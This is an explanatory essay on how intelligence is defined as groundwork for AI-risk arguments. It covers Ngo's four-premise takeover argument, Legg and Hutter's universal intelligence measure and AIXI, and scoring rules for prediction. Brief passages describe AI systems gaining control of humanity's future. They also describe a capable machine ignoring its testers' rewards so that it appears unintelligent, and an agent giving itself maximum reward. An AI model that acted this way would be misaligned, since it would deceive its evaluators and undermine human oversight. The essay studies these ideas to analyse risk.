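# What intelligence is and how machine intelligence differs from human intelligence: the groundwork for arguments about AI risk

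## The argument that AI is dangerous and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a contract or finding the fault in a program. For almost as long as the field has existed, some of its researchers have worried that machines could surpass humans at such tasks by so much that humans would lose control of the machines. People who make this argument usually reason from how intelligent machines could become to how much power they would then have, so how seriously to take the worry depends partly on the machines and partly on what "intelligence" means.

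### Four premises

One of the clearer versions of the argument comes from Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, starts from the fact that human intelligence, by way of technology and large organised societies, gives people more control over the world than any other species has. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people on most mental tasks.) If machines overtake people at the tasks by which people keep that control, and do not want to obey them, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He breaks the argument into four premises:

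1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones, so that the AIs aim at outcomes people would not want.
4. Building such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only "a significant chance" that all this comes true if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, so doubts compound. A reader who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance on that basis should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance.

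He also concedes that the short form of the argument rests on vague concepts, and nearly every important word in the list needs a definition. "Much more intelligent" makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts. "Agents" and "goals" require some way to tell a machine that pursues a goal from one that merely runs. "Control" could mean anything from commercial dominance to the power to overrule every government.

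"Intelligent" is the hardest of these terms to define. Ngo told Filan in the 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that researchers can name ingredients such as memory and planning but cannot yet explain in detail how they combine into general intelligence. He thinks one thing can still be more intelligent than another, just as one thing can be bigger than another. Height, weight and width are different measures, and none of them alone is "the" size of a thing, yet a machine can plainly be bigger than a person. He adds that the industrial revolution, which vastly increased people's use of energy, began before anyone had a precise concept of energy. The comparison with size works well when one thing is larger on every measure, but it doesn't settle whether a machine is more intelligent than people when it is far ahead of them at some tasks and behind them at others,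 as present systems are.

The vagueness of "intelligence" matters more if the word changes meaning during the argument, as the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon claimed in 2021. On their reading, the claim that machines could surpass people and escape control relies on *general* intelligence, the whole range of what human minds can do. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals relies instead on *instrumental* intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to an end. A being with general intelligence might reflect on its goals and drop the bad ones. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument survives careful analysis of the concepts. Whoever is right, any definition of intelligence used to defend the argument has to work in every premise.

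### Neural networks, training and agents

Nearly all leading AI systems are *neural networks*. A neural network is a very large calculation made up of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. One common rule turns negative sums into zero, so the unit puts out 0. If the second weight were 1, it would put out 4. The weights hold what the network has learned. A large network has many billions of them, and programmers don't set them by hand.

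*Training* sets them. A computer runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter that error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. If L is the error and w one of the weights, each step replaces w with

w − η · ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small number that fixes the size of the step. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of error; the skills that come out are whatever the adjustments happen to produce.

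A *language model* is a neural network whose developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text. After "The capital of France is", the model gives every possible next piece a probability. If "Paris" gets 0.25, the error by the standard measure is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If it gets 0.9, the error is only about 0.11. Training reduces this error, which raises the probability of the right word. The texts include proofs, computer programs and court judgments, and a network that predicts those well has learned a good deal about how they work. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was trained only to predict text, yet it set records on several other language tasks without specific training for them. Developers now train models further, for instance on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

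An *agent* is a system that takes in information and chooses actions that affect what happens next, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on and receives information from. A language model that only answers questions is barely an agent. It becomes one when a developer lets it run programs, read the results and try again, and the leading systems of late 2026 do this for long stretches without help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, concludes that public models are rapidly improving at abilities relevant to AI research and development, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to finish it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the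 length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that the update found some abilities still growing exponentially. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR's staff asked them to design new AI evaluations, the staff found none of the results useful.

Ngo's premise about large-scale goals requires more than agency in this thin sense. A chess program chooses moves, but it need not represent the world in which people play chess. Ngo therefore distinguishes the objective that designers built a system to achieve from any goals of the system's own, and he treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A strongly goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world, considers long plans, ranks them by their outcomes, gives weight to effects distant in space and time, works as a unit to carry out its chosen plan,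 and revises that plan when circumstances change. A calculator does none of this, while a satellite navigator that steers drivers around traffic jams does a little of the ranking.

He doubts that these abilities follow automatically from intelligence. A system might answer questions that no human can answer and still lack all of them. But an AI that works out for itself how to reach an assigned goal is more useful than one that waits for instructions, so he expects commercial pressure to favour it. The rapid spread of language models that act as agents has so far supported his prediction, at least for planning and revising plans. Whether such systems have large-scale goals of their own is a separate question.

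### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

*Narrow AI* does one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess and nothing else. *General intelligence* is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, and it comes in degrees. An AGI is a machine with general intelligence, though most writers reserve the term for one with about as much of it as people have.

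Two people coined the term "artificial general intelligence" independently. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a nanotechnology conference paper on the danger of a new arms race. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that could be used in place of people almost anywhere in industry or war. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001.

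In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with the working title "Real AI". He thought the title was too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. He did not love Legg's suggestion, "AGI", but liked it more than the others. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured, seemed insulting to existing programs because it implied they were weak. Philosophers, following John Searle, were also using that phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds.

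Early definitions of AGI do not quite agree. Gubrud asked whether a machine could replace a human brain at work. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a system that could learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was created, and that had some self-understanding and self-control. A huge collection of separately trained skills might do most existing jobs but fail to learn a new one. It would then be an AGI by Gubrud's 1997 standard but not by Goertzel and Pennachin's. The term still has no settled meaning, and Burnell and colleagues complain that people often use it as shorthand for highly capable systems of various kinds.

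*Superintelligence* is a more demanding term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did most to bring it into general use, defined it in his 2014 book of that name as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance across virtually all domains of interest. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) had earlier defined it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. This earlier definition excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess and was not vastly better than the best humans even at that. It also excludes companies and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual could. Bostrom considers them too loosely joined to count as intellects, and they lack some ordinary human abilities; nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example.

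Ngo defines a superintelligence as an AI that does better than all of humanity could if everyone coordinated globally, without help from other advanced AI. A machine that outperformed any living biologist, but not the world's laboratories working together, would meet Bostrom's standard in biology but not Ngo's. People resisting an AI could call on armies, companies and governments, so Ngo's stricter standard makes it easier to believe that a superintelligence could take control. It also makes it harder to believe that people will build one at all.

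### What intelligence leaves out

The definitions above are much broader than the everyday sense of intelligence, which often means doing well in examinations and invites the natural objection that professors do not run the world. Bostrom explicitly includes social skills and general wisdom. Ngo's example of work that calls for general intelligence is the job of a chief executive, who sets a company's direction, decides whom to hire, writes speeches and has to read competitors and governments correctly. Persuading people and judging whom to trust are mental tasks like any other. Intelligence in this sense does not include money, physical strength or official rank, and how far it can obtain them is a separate question.

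Consciousness is a more common source of confusion, partly because the word has several meanings. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate three things people may be asking about a dog or a chatbot: whether it really understands, whether it is aware of itself, and whether it has experiences, meaning that being it feels like something. Only the last is consciousness in the sense philosophers find mysterious. The other two are abilities, and a very capable machine would need a good deal of both.

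Ngo's premises concern what a system can do, what it aims at and what happens as a result, and none of them mentions experience. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) imagines a method that gives an existing AI consciousness without changing its intelligence. The system could then do exactly what it could do before. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of someone who analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious gives that person no reason to change the prediction. Gubrud likewise wrote in 1997 that his military machines need not be "conscious" to replace human brains. Yudkowsky and Soares compare consciousness in people to blood in a human arm, which the arm needs in order to work, although a robot arm works without it.

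Consciousness could still matter indirectly, in two ways that VanRullen describes. A conscious AI might feel empathy and so be safer, or the computations that produce consciousness might be necessary for very high intelligence, in which case the most dangerous systems would all be conscious. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, give the second idea some support. They hold that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle, but find that the features that would indicate consciousness, according to theories of it, overlap closely with those that general intelligence seems to require. Even if such a link exists, the danger would still come from what the system can do.

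*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) challenges this more directly. It argues that an AI that believed itself conscious might conclude that its own welfare outweighs everyone else's and that killing humanity is morally right, so AI that is provably not conscious would be safer. But the danger in this scenario comes from the belief and the goal that follows from it, and a machine with no experiences could hold the same belief, having learned from human writing to describe itself as people do. The case therefore belongs under Ngo's premise about conflicting goals, and the argument can be assessed without first settling whether machines are conscious, which is still uncertain. When Chandaria and colleagues ran illustrative assessments of current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories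 and readings of the evidence they assumed.

The last distinction, between intelligence and good character, is more controversial. Bostrom accepts that if ethics is a matter of reasoning, a superintelligence would be better at it than people are, but he denies that it would have to act on its conclusions. It could work out precisely what people value and still have making paperclips as its only goal. It could equally have the single goal of serving humanity, with no wish to free itself. This is an early statement of what he later named the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth will be moved by it, and Müller and Cannon's point about reflection also weighs against it. The argument that AI is dangerous requires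 only that greater intelligence does not by itself reliably bring good goals, not that it makes machines cruel or resentful of their makers.

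## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, chess programs and machines that nobody has built yet. Tests made for humans were unsuitable because an IQ score only ranks a person against other people, and some of the memory and arithmetic tasks in such tests are trivial for a computer.

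### From psychologists' definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, described it as good sense and adapting to circumstances. W. V. Bingham defined it as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own society. All ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. They also imply success, which requires a goal, though goals may differ from person to person. Their emphasis on learning implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence, defining intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

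Legg and Hutter's definition names no mental faculties, whereas a statement that 52 experts signed in the 1990s listed several, including reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such faculties, so their definition allows for a machine that achieves the same effect through faculties people lack.

### The formula

To turn the definition into a number, they have the agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing. They use reward instead of instructions because nobody can explain a task in words to a rat or to most machines. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins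 are biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

The environment includes the rule for assigning rewards, so each environment comes with its own goal. It also includes the agent's body, as Ngo noted in a 2021 discussion of *AGI safety from first principles*. The agent only sends instructions to that body, so physical strength does not count as intelligence.

Write π for the agent, μ for an environment, and V(π, μ) for the total reward the agent can expect there. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's *universal intelligence*, Υ, is then

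Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Chess is one, and nothing in standard physics suggests that the real world is uncomputable.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. Each environment μ is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), where K is the *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low K, because a short program can print a zero over and over. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the list of results will print it.

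Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but then gives 58, and the evidence alone cannot rule it out. An agent needs a preference for simplicity to work out what sort of environment it is in, and the weights favour agents that have one. The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is. An environment with a very intricate structure that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

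Suppose there were only three environments, with K equal to 2, 4 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1,024. Agent A earns nothing in the first two and the full reward of 1 in the third. Agent B earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.

- Υ(A) = 1/1,024 × 1 ≈ 0.001
- Υ(B) = 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/16 × 0.8 = 0.275

B scores about 280 times as high as A, although A is perfect at its speciality and B cannot do it at all. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter place the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions worked after which observations, because the crude learner picks up simple regularities almost anywhere. They don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people on this scale.

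### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises Υ, which he called AIXI, and he and Legg derived the measure from that work. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, with an initial weight of 2^(−K). After each observation, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

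If the first observation in the three-environment example is impossible in the 2-bit environment and certain in the other two, AIXI rules out the 2-bit environment and treats the 4-bit one as 2⁶, or 64, times as likely as the 10-bit one. AIXI doesn't need separate curiosity, because it tries something unfamiliar whenever it expects what it learns to bring more reward than it gives up by trying.

AIXI has the highest average performance over all environments, but it isn't necessarily the best in each. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car it drove, because a system that starts with knowledge of roads does better on Earth. This comparison is a little unfair. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI is a method of learning, so a fair comparison with a trained model would give AIXI the same training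 data. Even then, a specialised method may do better on a particular benchmark. AIXI is certain to perform best only as the set of tasks becomes very broad.

Nobody can build AIXI, because nobody can compute K in general. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output requires checking every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. Even if K were known, working through all possible futures would be infeasible in practice. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues report that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

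AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Ngo lists a system's understanding that it is part of the world as one mark of strong goal-directedness. AIXI lacks this understanding, though it is supposed to be an ideal of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses the problem.

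### Dependence on the programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists usually specify the language by choosing a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and call the chosen machine the reference machine. Suppose a different reference machine changes the three values of K from 2, 4 and 10 to 8, 10 and 1, while the agents and their rewards stay the same.

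| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight, first language | Weight, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/256 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |
| **Υ(A)** | | | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| **Υ(B)** | | | 0.275 | 0.004 |

A now wins by a factor of more than 100. This is consistent with the well-known theorem that changing the language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one language run programs written in the other. K is an exponent in the weight, so a shift of 9 bits, like that of the third environment, multiplies the weight by 2⁹, or 512. The theorem limits how much the weights can change, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents stay in the same order.

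Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of reference machine can put AIXI almost at the bottom of the scale. For example, an environment can give reward 0 for ever if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and reward 1 for ever if it starts with any other. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any behaviour that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is also a reference machine that gives it a score close to the maximum.

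The choice of language can make the agent perform badly as well as distort the score, because AIXI takes its initial beliefs from the same weights. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" set of weights that makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from a fixed routine means reward 0 forever. While AIXI keeps to the routine, it sees the same things whether or not this belief is true, so it never learns that the belief is false. Suppose the task is to predict a string of bits and the routine gets every third one right. AIXI keeps getting a third of the possible reward, though tossing a coin would get it half. It departs from the routine only if it expects the routine to bring almost no reward.

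An agent that explores more can escape this trap, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one way to explore. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to remove the dependence on language can mean taking steps the agent itself expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Improving the agent also would not fix the measure.

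The obvious defence of the measure is that these languages are contrived. Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that a change of language could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the languages were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural language for this purpose. One could require short translators to and from some standard language, but somebody would have to choose the standard. Even then, a short translator doesn't guarantee much, since a dogmatic machine that holds AIXI to its routine until expected reward falls below 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard language. The measure is therefore only partly independent of human standards, because it isn't based on what people are good at but people still have to choose the language. We can be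 confident in the ranking of two agents when it stays the same across many simple languages, but there is no general proof that it will.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection by rejecting Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to motivate their definition. Legg and Hutter claim only that this preference works best on average. They illustrate how it can fail with a game in which someone points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one to which the player says "yes", until the thirteenth "yes", when he shoots the player. By then "yes" is the intelligent answer, but a fool who says "no" survives. The average in their formula, however, already gives simple environments more weight. The "no free lunch" theorem doesn't apply to the definition for the same reason, since it concerns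 averages that treat all problems alike. An opponent who sees no reason to expect a simple world has been given little reason to accept the unequal weights.

### Turning the definition into a test

Legg and Hutter distinguish a definition from a test in reply to the objection that no one can compute Υ. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no regularity. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a set of tests and accept that these may miss some. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, a regular sequence built to pass them would count as random.

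Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated programs at random, ran each as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. Random generation gives shorter programs more weight, because each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program. The programs were in a variant of BF, a language with eight symbols. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a turn, to exclude those that never finish. About 90 per cent stayed within the limit. A random bit in each program determined whether the sign of its rewards was reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

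The choice of reference machine affects which environments count most. A machine that resembled Lisp would give more weight to environments with short descriptions in terms of lists, and one that resembled Prolog would give more weight to those with short descriptions in terms of logical rules. A very simple machine gives more weight to small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. Legg and Veness suggest that the ideal machine would have a structure resembling the real world, so that common real problems get high weight, but such a machine is far harder to develop. It would also bring back some of the dependence on human judgment that the definition was meant to remove.

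### Ability and motivation

Υ measures how much reward an agent collects. An agent may collect little because it can't do better or because it isn't trying to. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo uses "intelligence" only for the ability to understand how to do a task, not the motivation to apply it. In the 2021 discussion, a reader called Linch gave the example of a child who takes Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which one completes patterns of shapes, without caring about doing well. We can infer little about the child's ability from the resulting low score.

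An agent can be as capable as AIXI and still get the lowest possible score. What Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister" makes the same predictions and considers the same futures, but picks the action with the lowest expected reward. Scoring that badly is exactly as hard as scoring as well as AIXI, since replacing every reward r by 1 − r turns one task into the other. If each environment has the same weight as its copy with the rewards reversed in this way, an agent that acts at random scores halfway up the scale, far above the twin.

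This matters for the argument that AI is dangerous, because a machine with goals of its own might ignore the reward its testers offer. Testers who relied on its raw Υ score would then rate a very capable and possibly dangerous system as unintelligent. The orthogonality thesis also needs a measure of ability that stays the same when the goal changes, but raw Υ depends on the goal. The natural fix is to ask what an agent would score if it wanted reward. This is easy for the twin sister, because testers know her goal and can reverse it. For a person or a neural network, the tester would first have to find out what it is trying to do.

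Legg and Hutter concede that rewards for particular agents are not part of the universe, and that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the world and rewards the agent. They made this system part of the environment for convenience. If the agent controlled its own reward, it could simply give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, which score what happens by standards other than a reward signal. One earlier proposal of this kind is an agent that seeks surprise for its own sake. This widens the range of goals an agent can have, but without a common reward signal, agents' scores are no longer comparable.

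Linch also worried that if intelligence is defined as success across environments, more of it benefits an agent by definition, so whether it does is no longer an open question. An agent that could prove it wasn't clever enough to cheat might win more trust than a cleverer one, and so do better. Ngo accepted that in such cases the more successful agent might not be the one we would ordinarily call the cleverer thinker. He would prefer a definition based on mental processes such as planning and abstraction, though he thought starting with behaviour had been a good move while researchers were still reluctant to discuss AGI at all. Definitions based on performance remain in use partly because no one has worked out such an alternative.

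### What later definitions keep

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, still use the measure nearly two decades later, though in a way they call "not literal". They keep the idea of a continuous scale that runs from simple learners through AGI to AIXI, and allow that tasks of human interest might get extra weight. They define points on the scale by comparison with people. An AGI, by their definition, performs at about the human median on most mental tasks. A superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

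Others have changed what the measure rewards. Legg and Hutter left efficient use of computing power out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be *more* intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Agents that learn quickly from little data do score higher on their measure, and François Chollet later made efficiency in learning new skills the core of his own definition. The philosopher Ned Block argued against judging intelligence by behaviour, using the example of a machine that answers every question from a gigantic table of stored replies. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent if it really succeeded in a vast range of environments.

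Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, takes the opposite view of the table. He drops reward but keeps description length. He defines "intelligence density" as log N / C, where N is the number of independent correct outputs a system can produce in some domain, and C is the length of its full description in bits. A stored multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or roughly 0.01. Larger tables score lower, because C grows much faster than log N. A fixed program for multiplication can handle ever longer numbers without growing, so its density rises without limit, and Choi reserves the word "knowing" for systems like that. He looks at how density changes as the domain grows, because the raw values are a poor guide: a single logic gate scores 0.25, higher than the multiplication table. His measure also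 applies to one domain at a time, so it doesn't provide the single overall score that Legg and Hutter wanted.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition, including reward maximisation, by how well they match ordinary usage and how exact, fruitful and simple they are. He concludes that intelligence is best defined as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. AIXI predicts by weighing hypotheses and uses its predictions to choose actions, but Υ measures only the combined result.

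## Intelligence as prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by two kinds of work, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gives one combined score. Their definition appears in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Prediction* is forming accurate expectations about what is or will be true, and *steering* is choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. A driver predicts when she expects a traffic jam at the bridge and steers when she turns off to avoid it.

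Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence with an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all turn another kind of energy into motion. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent. They divide that work into prediction and steering because there is a common standard for good predictions but none for where to steer. The stock market predicts short-term share prices across thousands of companies better than any one person, and the chess program Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate better than any person. Both are very narrow, and neither is built like a brain.

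### How to score a prediction

Suppose the sky is blue on 80 per cent of days and grey on the rest, and each morning a forecaster with no other information states the probability that it will be blue. The simplest way to score her is by the probability she gave to what then happened. If she truthfully says 0.8, she scores 0.8 on blue days and 0.2 on grey ones, an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares use the same numbers but give 0.64, which leaves out the grey days.) If she claims to be certain of blue, she scores 1 on blue days and 0 on grey ones, an average of 0.80. This method rewards exaggeration, so an AI trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

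The *logarithmic score* solves this problem. It is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so it is 0 for a correct claim of certainty and negative for anything else. Saying 0.8 now earns −0.50 on average. Saying 0.99 earns −0.93, because every grey day costs her ln 0.01, or about −4.6. If she says 1, the first grey day costs her an infinite amount. In general, if the true chance is q and she says p, her average score is

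q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster gives it probability p, the slope of her expected logarithmic score as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is zero only when p = q, so she does best by stating the true chance.

Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if a forecaster always expects a worse score when she states anything other than what she believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that there are infinitely many such rules. The best known besides the logarithm is the *Brier score*, the negative of the sum of squared errors over all possible answers. The table gives the average scores when the true chance of blue is 0.8.

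| Stated chance of blue | Probability itself as score | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | −0.40 | −0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.39 | −0.93 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.40 | −∞ |

The honesty requirement alone therefore doesn't single out the logarithm. Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* adds the requirement that the total score should not depend on how the questions are divided up. Suppose a forecaster gives a blue sky 0.8 and dry ground 0.5, treats the two as independent, and is right about both. Scored separately, she gets ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 = −0.92. If she is instead scored on whether the day will be both blue and dry, her probability is 0.4 and her score is ln 0.4, which is also −0.92. The scores match because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition.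 Her Brier score, by contrast, would be −0.58 for two separate questions and −0.54 for one combined question with four possible answers.

The logarithmic rule is also the only proper scoring rule that depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. (With just two possible outcomes, every rule does this, since one probability determines the other.) Earlier proofs assumed that the score changes smoothly with the probability, but *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) shows that this assumption is unnecessary. It is less clear whether a rule should ignore the probabilities given to other outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists prefer rules that give some credit for near misses, so that when the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecaster who expected 21 scores better than one who expected 35. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation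 and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. In the table, the Brier score puts a forecaster who says 0.99 slightly ahead of one who says 0.6, while the logarithmic score puts the first far behind. So there is no single objective ranking of imperfect forecasters. But 0.8 is the best answer under every strictly proper rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares mainly need this weaker point. Two minds with the same information that keep getting better at predicting the sky, by any of these rules, will end up making nearly the same predictions.

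The condition about having the same information matters because what an agent observes depends partly on what it does. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic" AIXI never corrected its false belief because it never took the action that would have tested that belief. Agents that steer differently may keep disagreeing about things that only one of them has tried.

### Why a theory of good choices leaves the goal open

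Predicting well is not enough to choose well. Yudkowsky describes a 1966 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards showed people a random sequence of cards, 70 per cent blue and 30 per cent red, and asked them to guess each card in advance. They guessed blue about 70 per cent of the time. Even when they earned a nickel for each correct guess, they guessed blue only about 76 per cent of the time. Guessing in the same proportions as the cards is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time, while always guessing blue is right 70 per cent of the time. The people in the experiment seem to have learned the proportions quite accurately but used them poorly.

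The standard theory of good choices starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it using a choice of holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure how strongly she prefers one to another by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set the *utility* of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is 0.75. This equals the lottery's *expected utility*, which is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their chances.

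Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries always favour the one with the higher expected utility, for some set of utilities, exactly when they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
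- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C.
- **Independence:** if it likes B at least as much as A, this doesn't change when the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both.

These conditions restrict how preferences fit together, but not which outcomes someone can prefer. Someone with the opposite tastes, who gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 0.25 and Cardiff 0, also meets all four. So would someone who ranked the cities by how many paperclips they contain.

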